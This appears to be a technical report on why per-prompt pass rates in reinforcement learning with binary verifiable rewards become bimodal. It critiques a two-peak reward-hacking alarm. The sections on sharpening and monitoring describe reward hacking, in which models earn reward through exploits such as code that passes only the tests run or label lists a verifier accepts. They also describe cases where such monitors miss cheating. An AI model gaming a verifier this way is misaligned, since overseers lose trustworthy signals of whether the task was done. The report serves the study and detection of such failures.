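# When bimodal per-prompt pass rates are expected under binary verifiable rewards

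## What is a pass rate, and what does "bimodal" describe?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program checks it, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more probable. Much of the work concerns mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe a checker that either compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails.

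The checking program is usually called the verifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends verifiers over learned scoring models because they take little compute, are deterministic and are hard to game, provided that passing the check amounts to doing the task. Some checks don't meet this condition because they accept answers that don't do the task.

During training, a model often succeeds nearly always on some prompts and almost never on others, with fewer prompts in between. The distribution of its per-prompt success rates is then bimodal, meaning it has two peaks. Some people who monitor training runs regard a bimodal reward distribution as a symptom of cheating. rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, the documentation for an automatic alarm, treats it this way. Whether the alarm makes sense depends on which quantity has the bimodal distribution.

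### One prompt, eight answers

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a word problem as a sample training prompt. A hiker walks 12 miles to a mountain at 4 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. How many hours does the hike take? The correct answer is 5.

In training, the model answers this prompt several times, say eight. It generates each answer separately, picking every token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to probabilities, so two answers can differ in their reasoning and result. Suppose that two of the eight end in 5 and the other six end in some other number. The verifier returns two 1s and six 0s.

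The eight answers form a group, so the group size, G, is 8. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 and 16 as the conventional sizes, though *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used 128 for a small model. The observed pass fraction is k/G, where k is the number of answers in the group that earned reward 1. Here it is 2/8, or 0.25.

The pass rate, p, is the true probability that the current model's answer to this prompt earns reward 1. As the trainer samples more answers from the same model, the observed fraction of successes converges to p. A group of eight answers gives only a rough estimate. It can produce only nine different fractions, and when p is 0.25, only 31% of groups contain exactly two successes, while about 10% contain none.

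A pass rate depends on both the prompt and the model, so every training update can change it. It also depends on the sampling settings. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* sampled its training answers at a temperature of 1.0 and its evaluation answers at 0.6 (a lower temperature shifts more probability to the most likely tokens), so the same model could have different pass rates on the same prompt in training and evaluation. Length limits also affect the pass rate, because an answer cut off before its final line normally gets a reward of 0.

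In this report, the pass rate is the probability of a rewarded answer, which Moya and colleagues call the acceptance probability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the probability of a correct answer. The two probabilities are equal if the verifier makes no mistakes.

### From rewards to advantages

In each training step, the trainer samples a group of answers to each prompt in a batch and passes every answer to the verifier. A formula converts the verifier's rewards into advantages, the numbers that determine how training raises or lowers each answer's probability. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, and the next step starts with the updated model.

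The formula that matters most here comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect, and judges each answer against that estimate. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average of the group instead. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

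Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives the same formula. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to the scores of a learned reward model, with 64 answers per question. When rewards are 0 or 1, the mean and standard deviation depend only on k and G. Bay and Yearick show that the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G.

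For the hiking problem, k = 2 and G = 8, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √12/8, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes the reasoning in the two correct answers more probable and the reasoning in the six wrong ones less probable. Advantages are larger in magnitude for rarer outcomes. A single correct answer among eight would receive +2.65, and a single wrong one would receive −2.65.

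Now suppose that the eight answers are all wrong or all right. Every reward then equals the mean (0 if they are wrong, 1 if they are right), so the numerator is 0 for every answer. The standard deviation is also 0, which would leave the formula undefined as 0/0. Programmers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator (one millionth in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*), which makes every advantage exactly 0.

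Bay and Yearick call a group silent when all its answers receive the same reward, which makes every GRPO advantage zero. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, changes the advantages in the two-of-eight case to +0.75 and −0.25. But even without the division, eight identical rewards give eight zeros, because there is no contrast between better and worse answers to learn from.

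Silent groups are common (44% of groups of eight, by Bay and Yearick's calculation for one large set of maths problems), and trainers monitor them. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the manual for another training library, describes a logged metric for the share of groups with zero standard deviation. It treats a share that stays high, for example above 0.5, as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the tasks are badly matched to the model. A prompt's pass rate can still change when its group is silent, because updates from other prompts alter the same parameters, and some versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which applies whatever the rewards are.

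### Three distributions, one word

People use "bimodal" to describe at least three different distributions in this setting, and much of the confusion about two-peaked rewards comes from switching between them without saying so.

Pooled rewards are the individual 0s and 1s from many prompts in a single list, without the prompt labels. The tool rlwatch gathers up to 200 of these rewards and runs a statistical test for more than one peak. Its documentation describes two clusters as "normal" and "hacked" rewards.

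Observed pass fractions are different, with one value of k/G for each prompt. Bay and Yearick are referring to these fractions when they call the solve rates in Big-Math "sharply bimodal". Big-Math is a collection of maths problems. For each of the 215,608 problems in their analysis, it records the fraction of 64 attempts that Llama-3.1-8B got right.

True pass rates also give one value per prompt, and most claims about learning are about them, but no log contains them. For instance, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that 50 epochs of GRPO (50 passes through the training problems) pushed the distribution of per-prompt pass rates towards 0 and 1. The evidence is a series of histograms of estimated pass rates. The leftmost bar in each counts the prompts with no correct sampled answers, some of which may have had a true pass rate slightly above zero.

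The table uses five invented prompts to show how far the three can differ. It lists each prompt's true pass rate and the most likely number of successes in a group of eight.

| Prompt | True pass rate p | Eight rewards | Observed pass fraction k/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.875 |
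| E | 0.90 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

The pooled rewards are twenty 0s and twenty 1s, so their histogram has two equal spikes. The observed pass fractions run from 0 for prompt A to 1 for prompt E, and neither of those two groups gives a training signal. The true pass rates run only from 0.10 for A to 0.90 for E.

If we replace the five prompts with five others, each with a pass rate of 0.5 and four successes in eight, the pooled list is still twenty 0s and twenty 1s. But the observed fractions and the true pass rates now have a single peak, at 0.5. The pooled list shows how often the model succeeded overall, but not how the successes were spread across prompts.

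Endpoint peaks are concentrations of prompts at or near pass rates of zero and one. A histogram of observed fractions can show taller endpoint peaks than the true pass rates have, as the table suggests. It can also show none. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling, which discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch holds only mixed groups. A histogram of that final batch has nothing at 0 or 1, however many prompts the model always fails or always solves.

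### Sharpening and reward hacking

Policy sharpening, in which a model concentrates its probability on fewer kinds of answer, is one of two competing explanations for endpoint peaks that grow during training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) describes it as putting more probability on solutions that were already readily available, which improves success on a single try but often narrows the range of problems the model can solve in many tries.

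Sharpening concentrates the model's answers to a single prompt, and this need not produce peaks at zero and one in the distribution of pass rates across prompts in any simple way. A prompt's pass rate rises towards one if the model settles on a correct answer and falls towards zero if it settles on a wrong one. For example, if training moves two prompts from pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8 to 0 and 1, average success on a single try stays at 0.5, but the chance of solving the harder prompt at least once in eight tries drops from 83% to zero. How regular this process is remains in dispute. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports data that contradict the idea that a fixed rule turns each old pass rate into a new one.

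The other explanation is reward hacking, which in RLVR means that verifier reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it similarly. Reward hacking happens through an exploit, a way of earning reward 1 without doing the intended task. For example, a program may pass the tests that the verifier runs but fail on inputs that those tests omit. Moya and colleagues also cite an inductive reasoning task, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels.

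On any prompt, the pass rate p is the probability of a correct answer that passes plus the probability of an exploit, which is a wrong answer that passes. A pass rate of 0.9 can consist entirely of correct answers, or of 0.1 correct answers and 0.8 exploits, and the verifier's rewards don't distinguish the two cases. If correct answers then rise from 0.1 to 0.15 and exploits from 0.8 to 0.84, the pass rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The prompt joins the peak near 1, where it looks the same as a prompt the model has learned to solve.

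A peak near one may contain prompts the model has mastered, prompts where it exploits the grader, or both. A peak near zero may contain prompts that were always too hard as well as prompts on which training has made the model worse. A run is healthy, in this report, if the answers it rewards do the intended task. Which splits would appear in a healthy run with binary grading, prompts of uneven difficulty, groups of eight or sixteen answers and ordinary learning, and which would not?

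## Why does a test for two peaks fail on pooled 0/1 rewards?

Binary grading is the easiest of these causes to assess because it produces two peaks in the pooled rewards, at 0 and 1, whatever the model is doing. An alarm that checks for two clusters will therefore go off during healthy training, and rlwatch's rules are specific enough to calculate when.

### The published rules

rlwatch is a small open-source Python library that messages its users when a training run's metrics look wrong. It makes two checks for reward hacking at every step.

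rlwatch's variance check compares the current reward variance with a baseline from early in the run. After a 50-step warm-up, rlwatch measures the baseline over the next 20 steps and then keeps it fixed. It issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert when it exceeds six times. According to rlwatch's *Detectors*, a critical alert means "you should probably stop the run".

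The two-peak check applies Hartigan's dip test, which tests whether a sample could come from a distribution with one peak, to the pooled list of up to 200 rewards. A p-value below 0.05 triggers a warning. rlwatch's *Playbook*, a troubleshooting guide, explains this warning without making an exception for 0/1 rewards. It first recommends reading the model's answers, which is sensible whatever caused the warning. It also suggests clamping rewards to a range such as −2 to 2, which would leave every 0 and 1 unchanged.

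The two-peak rule doesn't seem to be standard advice. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* recommends tracking the percentages of answers with high, medium and low rewards. Predibase, a fine-tuning company, recommends monitoring reward variance but gives no threshold. A table of worrying reward histograms in walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* includes rewards that are almost all 0, almost all 1 or long-tailed, but not rewards with two peaks. To detect reward hacking, walkinglabs checks whether reward rises while measures such as answer length change oddly and results on independent evaluations get worse.

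*The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide to GRPO, warns about bimodal distributions of answer lengths, not of rewards. It also treats a sudden drop in reward spread as a frequent sign that the model has found a shortcut, whereas rlwatch warns about a sudden rise. So rlwatch is an example of how someone might apply a two-peak test to rewards, not evidence of a consensus.

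### What the dip test measures

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced the test in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It works with the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of the sample at or below each value x. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's curve and the one-peaked curve that fits it best:

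dip = min over one-peaked curves G of (max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|)

A small dip means that some one-peaked distribution matches the sample closely. The largest possible dip is 0.25.

Now take a list of rewards in which a share q are 1s. Its cumulative curve has two jumps, one of height 1 − q at reward 0 and one of height q at reward 1. As lecture notes in MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) explain, a one-peaked curve can jump at only one point, which must be its peak. At one of the two rewards, then, G is continuous while F jumps. Even if G passes through the middle of that jump, it misses F by half the jump's height. The best choice is to let G match the taller jump and miss half of the shorter one, which gives

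dip = min(q, 1 − q)/2

For example, suppose that 30% of rewards are 1s. Let G put 70% of its probability at 0 and spread the other 30% evenly between 0 and 2. Just below 1, F is 0.70 and G is 0.85. At 1, F rises to 1.00 and G is still 0.85. The gap is 0.15 in both places, which is half the share of 1s, and no one-peaked curve has a smaller maximum gap from F.

To decide whether a dip is large, statisticians compare it with dips from random samples of a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution is completely flat, so it only just counts as having one peak. The standard table of critical values comes from about a million simulated samples at each sample size, and MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) fits formulas to the results for large samples. For a p-value of 0.05 and n rewards, the critical dip is approximately

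(0.5459 − 0.3381/√n)/√n

With 200 rewards, the threshold is 0.0369. The dip of a 0/1 list exceeds it when min(q, 1 − q) is above 0.0738, so the rarer reward must appear at least 15 times. rlwatch also lets users choose a stricter p-value, with 0.01 or 0.001 suggested for fewer false positives. The handout's formulas for those levels change this range of q only slightly.

| p-value threshold | Critical dip for 200 rewards | Number of 1s that triggers the warning | Success share |
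|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0369 | 15 to 185 | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0426 | 18 to 182 | 9% to 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.0497 | 20 to 180 | 10% to 90% |

A healthy run with a success share anywhere in these ranges must trigger the warning. At 50% success the dip is 0.25, the maximum and nearly seven times the critical value. Four rewards can be enough: in the manual for the R version of the test, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, Maechler and Ringach (2025) use the sample 0, 0, 1, 1 as an example, and its p-value is 0. (These figures apply to the real dip test. If the package that provides it isn't installed, rlwatch uses a rougher approximation.)

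The test correctly detects two peaks in a distribution with many 0s and many 1s. But the verifier can only return those two values, so the peaks alone aren't evidence of cheating.

The warning can also fail to appear when a model is cheating. If an exploit spreads to nearly every answer and raises the success rate to 97%, a list of 200 rewards contains about six 0s. Its dip is then only 0.015, so the warning would stop.

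### When can the variance triple?

For 0/1 rewards with a success share of q, the variance is q(1 − q). This is zero when all the rewards are the same and largest, at 0.25, when half are 1s. The variance can therefore triple only if it starts below about 0.083 (0.25/3), which requires a baseline success share below about 9% or above about 91%. It can exceed six times its baseline only if the success share starts below about 4.4% or above about 95.6%.

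The table shows the success share at which each alert would begin for several baselines.

| Baseline success share | Baseline variance | Warning (3×) | Critical alert (6×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | success rises to 6.3% | success rises to 13.6% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | success rises to 17.2% | never |
| 30% | 0.21 | never | never |
| 95% | 0.0475 | success falls to 82.8% | never |

Success rates on difficult tasks often start low. If a model goes from 2% to 14% by solving more problems, it is improving as intended, but rlwatch would issue a critical alert. If an exploit took a run from 30% to 95%, the variance would fall from 0.21 to 0.0475 and the check would not flag it. From a baseline of 95%, the variance can triple only if success falls, whereas reward hacking raises rewards.

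Chance can also trigger the check. If a step contains 64 answers, each with a 2% probability of success, the average number of successes is 1.3. But even if the model doesn't change, about nine steps in a thousand will have five or more successes, which is enough to push the variance past three times the baseline.

rlwatch's documentation partly acknowledges the problem. It recommends a higher multiplier for intrinsically variable rewards, and its example is a sparse 0/1 reward, for which ordinary variation between steps can look like a fivefold change. If a user raises the multiplier to 10, the run with a 2% baseline triggers a warning at about 27% success instead of 6.3%. This reduces the number of false alarms from chance, but ordinary learning can still take a model past 27%. And runs with baselines between about 2.6% and 97.4% could no longer trigger the check at all.

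### What pooling hides

The *Playbook* describes the two-peak alert as a subtle signal that can appear even when the mean and variance look fine. This can happen with continuous rewards, but with 0/1 rewards the mean, q, determines the variance, the dip and the whole histogram. The variance and two-peak alerts therefore monitor average success indirectly. rlwatch calls its separate alert for steady drift in the mean reward "genuinely ambiguous" because healthy training also raises rewards. The same caution applies to the other two alerts when rewards are binary.

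Average success can't show whether pass rates have split, as the earlier five-prompt example showed. Even if the model always fails five hundred prompts and always solves another five hundred, the pooled histogram of rewards looks about the same as it would for a thousand prompts that each have a pass rate of 0.5.

The variance of pooled rewards has two parts, and pooling adds them together. Let pᵢ be the pass rate of prompt i and μ the average pass rate, with the same number of answers to every prompt. Then

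μ(1 − μ) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the within-prompt variance, which comes from the model sometimes passing and sometimes failing on the same prompt. The variance of the pᵢ is the between-prompt variance, which comes from some prompts being easier for the model than others. The equation holds because the within-prompt variance equals μ minus the average of pᵢ², and the between-prompt variance equals the average of pᵢ² minus μ², so their sum is μ − μ².

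Each set of prompts in the next table has an average pass rate of 0.5.

| Pass rates | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Equal numbers at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The pooled variance is 0.25 in every row, while the share that comes from differences between prompts rises from 0% to 100%. A monitor that keeps the prompt labels can estimate the between-prompt and within-prompt variance separately, with a correction for small groups. Better tests for an unexpected split also need those labels.

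Within-prompt variation in rewards matters for learning because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Hugging Face's TRL library logs this variation as `reward_std`, the average standard deviation within reward groups. verl-omni logs a similar average and treats a decline as an early warning that rewards are saturating.

Von Csefalvay suggests an alert when reward_std falls below 0.05. With binary rewards and groups of eight, a mixed group has a standard deviation of at least √7/8, or about 0.33, so an average below 0.05 means that in at least about 85% of groups, all eight rewards are the same. The alert doesn't distinguish between prompts the model always solves, always fails or always cheats on.

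rlwatch's *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)* trains GPT-2, a small language model, to begin its answers with "YES", with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The tutorial states that a run with a safe learning rate will produce no alerts, and presents this as a guarantee against false positives. But in this example rlwatch takes its metrics from TRL's logs, and its dip test, which checks for two peaks, runs only when it receives individual rewards. If the logs supply only reward_std, the test never runs on the tutorial's 0/1 rewards, so the absence of alerts is no evidence that the test suits them.

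### Rewards that should have one peak

A two-peak test makes more sense when rewards are continuous and a healthy run should give them a single peak. Suppose a learned reward model scores most answers near 0.4, with fewer scores further away on either side. If a second cluster then appears near 0.9, the model being trained may have learned a style of answer that the reward model overrates, and someone should read the answers in that cluster.

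The dip test gives a significant result much less easily on continuous data than on 0/1 rewards. Maechler and Ringach give an example with 100 numbers, half from a normal distribution and half from the same distribution shifted by three standard deviations. Most of the time, the test finds no significant evidence of a second peak. With 0/1 rewards, 15 successes among 200 are enough for a significant result.

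Even continuous rewards can have two peaks for harmless reasons. The prompts may mix easy and hard tasks, or the total reward may add a fixed formatting bonus to a quality score, so answers with and without the bonus form separate clusters. A sensible alarm would compare the current distribution with one from earlier in the same run. rlwatch does this for variance, but its documentation describes no such baseline for the dip test. Without one, the test would flag rewards that had two peaks from the start.

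## Are pass rates already split before reinforcement learning?

Pass rates are often split before reinforcement learning starts, because a training set may mix one-step arithmetic with olympiad problems, and the model has already learned to solve some of them in earlier training. The expected strength of the split depends on how difficulty varies across the prompts, which a two-parameter curve describes fairly well.

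### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a standard model for a collection of probabilities. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. Its density at a pass rate of p is

f(p) = p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total area 1. The parameter α controls the shape near 0. If α is above 1, the density shrinks to nothing as p approaches 0, so very few prompts are nearly hopeless. If α is below 1, the exponent is negative and the density climbs without limit, although the area under it stays finite. The parameter β does the same near 1. When both equal 1 the curve is flat, and when both are below 1 it has a peak at each end.

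To get from pass rates to counts, we average the binomial distribution over the Beta. The result is the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the share of prompts with k successes in n attempts:

P(k) = (n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

The table applies both formulas to several shapes, with 64 attempts per prompt.

| α, β | Shape | p below 0.1 | p above 0.9 | Never solved in 64 | Always solved in 64 |
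|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | one peak, at 0.5 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1, 1 | flat | 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | peaks at both ends | 20% | 20% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.2, 0.2 | taller peaks at both ends | 34% | 34% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5, 2 | one peak, at 0 | 46% | 0.4% | 16% | 0.02% |

The first four rows all have an average pass rate of 0.5, but they differ in how much of the pooled variance comes from differences between prompts. For a Beta distribution, this share is 1/(α + β + 1), and it rises from 20% in the first row to 71% in the fourth.

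### Big-Math before training

Bay and Yearick analysed 215,608 Big-Math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems (about 8,600) and passed every attempt on 7.2% (about 15,500). Pass rates on the rest were spread broadly in between.

If the distribution of pass rates were flat, every count of correct answers from 0 to 64 would be equally likely, and each endpoint would hold 1/65 of the problems, about 1.5%. In Big-Math, the share of never-solved problems is 2.6 times as large, and that of always-solved problems is 4.7 times as large. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.5, we would expect none of the 215,608 problems to be at either endpoint.

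A Beta distribution with α of about 0.63 and β of about 0.53 reproduces both endpoint shares. Both parameters are below 1, so the curve peaks at both ends. It doesn't match the whole histogram, though, because it implies that 36% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, and Bay and Yearick found 43% when they drew groups from the recorded answers. Big-Math must therefore have more problems near the ends, but not at them, than the curve predicts.

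These figures also depend on how the problems were chosen. Bay and Yearick worked from a processed copy of the dataset, and they treat its solve rates as one realistic spread of difficulty, not as pass rates from a point in a training run. Adding textbook exercises raises the upper peak without any change in the model. Deleting problems that the model never solved shrinks the peak near zero but doesn't remove it. If someone deleted every Big-Math problem with 0 or 64 successes and then sampled 64 new answers to each of the others, about 4% of the remaining problems would have 0 or 64 successes the second time, under the Beta curve above.

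### What repeated attempts show about the peak at zero

Big-Math has 64 attempts per problem, which is too few to show the shape of the lower peak in detail; thousands of attempts show it more clearly. For a prompt with pass rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.5, about one in a thousand would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

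A set of prompts behaves differently from a single prompt if many pass rates lie near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when pass rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the share of prompts still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α and β both at 0.5, 7.0% of prompts remain unsolved after 64 attempts and 3.5% after 256, so halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Progress slows because the easier prompts are solved early, leaving mostly prompts with tiny pass rates.

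A converse also holds under mild conditions. If the negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts falls as k^(−b) for large k, the density of pass rates near zero must behave like p^(b − 1). An exponent b below 1 therefore indicates a peak at zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed 10,000 attempts by each of seven Pythia language models at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The fitted exponent was well below 1 for all seven models, rising from 0.194 for the smallest, with 70 million parameters, to 0.370 for the largest, with 12 billion. According to the fitted formulas, the smallest model solves about 0.03% of the problems in one attempt and 26% within 10,000, while the largest solves about 1.6% and 87%.

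These results support a peak at a pass rate of 0 but not at 1. The highest pass rates were typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to rescale their curves to end at a maximum below 1. Weak models on hard problems produce a distribution like the one in the last row of the first table.

The fitting method also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the estimated pass rates into bins and fitted their curve to the number of problems in each bin. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, which shares several authors with that work, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 10,000 simulated problems whose true pass rates were uniform. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, suggesting a peak that did not exist. Fitting the beta-binomial directly to each problem's count of successes avoided most of the distortion.

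In another simulation, Kazdan and colleagues used 64 problems with uniform pass rates and only 256 attempts in total. When they predicted the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts, the typical error was about 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 for the direct one. The Pythia exponents are more reliable because they came from success curves over thousands of attempts, not from the binned fit. But a Beta fit to the small groups in a training log should use the counts directly.

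### Never solved and impossible

Sixty-four attempts at a problem can't establish that its pass rate is exactly 0 or 1. If the pass rate is 1%, all 64 attempts fail 53% of the time, and if it is 4.6%, they all fail 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick call the 11.2% of Big-Math problems at the two ends "irreducible", on the grounds that no group size could produce both right and wrong answers to them, but a large enough group may do so for some of these problems.

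For such problems, the Beta curve gives an expected pass rate of (α + k)/(α + β + n) after k successes in n attempts. For a Big-Math problem with no successes in 64 attempts, this is about 1%. At that rate, roughly one in thirteen groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer, which gives training something to reinforce.

The estimate assumes that pass rates follow a smooth curve with no problems at exactly zero, which is very hard to test from counts alone. Kazdan and colleagues show this with an artificial set in which half the problems have a pass rate of 0.3 and half are impossible. With too few attempts on the impossible half, their method can't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones and overestimates how many the model will eventually solve. They improve the estimate by always giving the next attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far. They also try a model that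 adds a separate group of problems with a pass rate of exactly zero.

More attempts narrow the range of plausible pass rates but don't reduce it to a single value. After 10,000 straight failures, a pass rate of 0.03% is still plausible. Likewise, a model that solves a prompt 64 times in a row may still fail occasionally.

### Two peaks from one population

A Beta distribution is a single smooth curve, yet it has two peaks whenever both its parameters are below 1. Two peaks in the pass rates are therefore not enough to show that there are two groups of prompts, such as easy and hard, or two kinds of behaviour, such as honest work and cheating.

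Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested whether a single Beta distribution is enough to describe real results. They took 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts at each task, and fitted mixtures of one to four Beta distributions to different numbers of those attempts. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a closer fit but penalizes extra parameters, selected a single Beta in 95% of the fits.

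Most of those fits used small benchmarks, which weakens the result. A second component adds three parameters, so with 30 tasks the criterion selects it only if it makes the data at least about 164 times as likely. On the competition maths benchmarks (30 to 53 tasks), the criterion selected one component in 98% of fits for one collection and 93% for the other. But on the four of the 104 combinations that used 3,600 graduate-level questions across 72 fields, it selected one component only 43% of the time. With at least 35 attempts per question, 75% of the fits on those questions had two or more components.

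A second component needn't correspond to a second population. It may only correct for a smooth distribution that isn't quite Beta-shaped, and Big-Math's doesn't appear to be. The 95% figure shows that a single Beta curve often describes the data adequately, but not that those benchmarks had two peaks, because a single Beta can have any of the shapes in the first table. On the 3,600 questions, Tironi and colleagues fitted single Betas to five attempts per question and predicted measures of success over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 percentage points. Calculating directly from the observed fractions gave an error of 13.7 points.

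Pass rates can have two peaks even when prompt difficulty follows a single bell curve. Suppose each prompt's difficulty determines its log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, and that these log-odds follow a bell curve across prompts. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. Because pass rates can't go below 0 or above 1, a wide bell curve of log-odds puts many prompts close to those limits. If the curve is centred on 0, the pass rates have two peaks once its standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.4.

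| Average log-odds | Standard deviation | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| 0 | 3 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 35% | 61% |
| −3 | 3 | 61% | 35% | 4% |

In the second row, difficulty has one peak, at medium, but pass rates have two. This happens even though no group of prompts is special and the model works the same way at both ends of the pass-rate range.

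Two populations of prompts can also produce a distribution of pass rates with only one peak. If half the prompts have pass rates that follow a Beta(2, 4) distribution and the other half follow a Beta(4, 2) distribution, the groups have average pass rates of one third and two thirds, but their combined distribution has a single peak at 0.5. Finding out whether a set contains two populations therefore requires information besides the pass rates, such as each prompt's topic or source.

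### How the model and the dataset move the peaks

The last two rows of the table also show how pass rates on the same prompts change with a stronger or weaker model. If the stronger model's log-odds are higher by 3 on every prompt, the share of prompts above 0.9 rises from 23% to 61%, and the share below 0.1 falls from 23% to 4%. Real improvements are less uniform, but they shift pass rates in the same direction. The Pythia models show an early stage of this shift. Average success in one attempt rose about fiftyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but hardly any problems came near a pass rate of one.

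Changing the prompts has similar effects. Harder problems enlarge the lower peak, easier ones enlarge the upper peak, and a mixture of very easy and very hard problems enlarges both. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design partly explains the patterns they found, because designers deliberately include a range of difficulty and avoid problems that are far too easy or too hard. They add that researchers may pay more attention to datasets with striking patterns. Training sets aren't necessarily selected in these ways.

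The 4.0% and 7.2% from Big-Math describe one model with 8 billion parameters on one collection of problems, so other runs shouldn't be expected to match them. A much stronger model could start with a pass rate near one on most of those problems. To get a baseline for its own run, a team can sample answers from its starting model before the first update, using the prompts and sampling settings it will use in training, and save the number of correct answers for each prompt.

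## How much of the split comes from sampling few answers?

With only eight or sixteen answers per prompt, the pass fractions in a training log can differ a lot from the true pass rates, especially near 0 and 1. Small groups therefore exaggerate the peaks at both ends, by an amount that depends on G, the number of answers per prompt.

### When do all the answers agree?

Suppose the model answers a prompt G times independently, with the same pass rate p each time. The chance that all the answers pass is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen in the same group, so the chance of a silent group is the sum:

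silent-group rate = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table gives the silent-group rate for pass rates of 0.5 and above. The rate is symmetric around 0.5, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has the same silent-group rate as one with 0.9.

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
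| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a pass rate of 0.9, a group of eight answers has a 43% chance of eight passes and a 38% chance of seven, so a perfect score is the most likely result even though the model fails the prompt one time in ten. Keeping the rate of silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, below 10% takes groups of 22 answers at a pass rate of 0.9 and 230 at 0.99.

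A group with no correct answers also gives little information about p. When p is 31%, all eight answers are wrong about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper limit for p after 0 of 8 is about 31%. The limit is 53% after 0 of 4 and 17% after 0 of 16.

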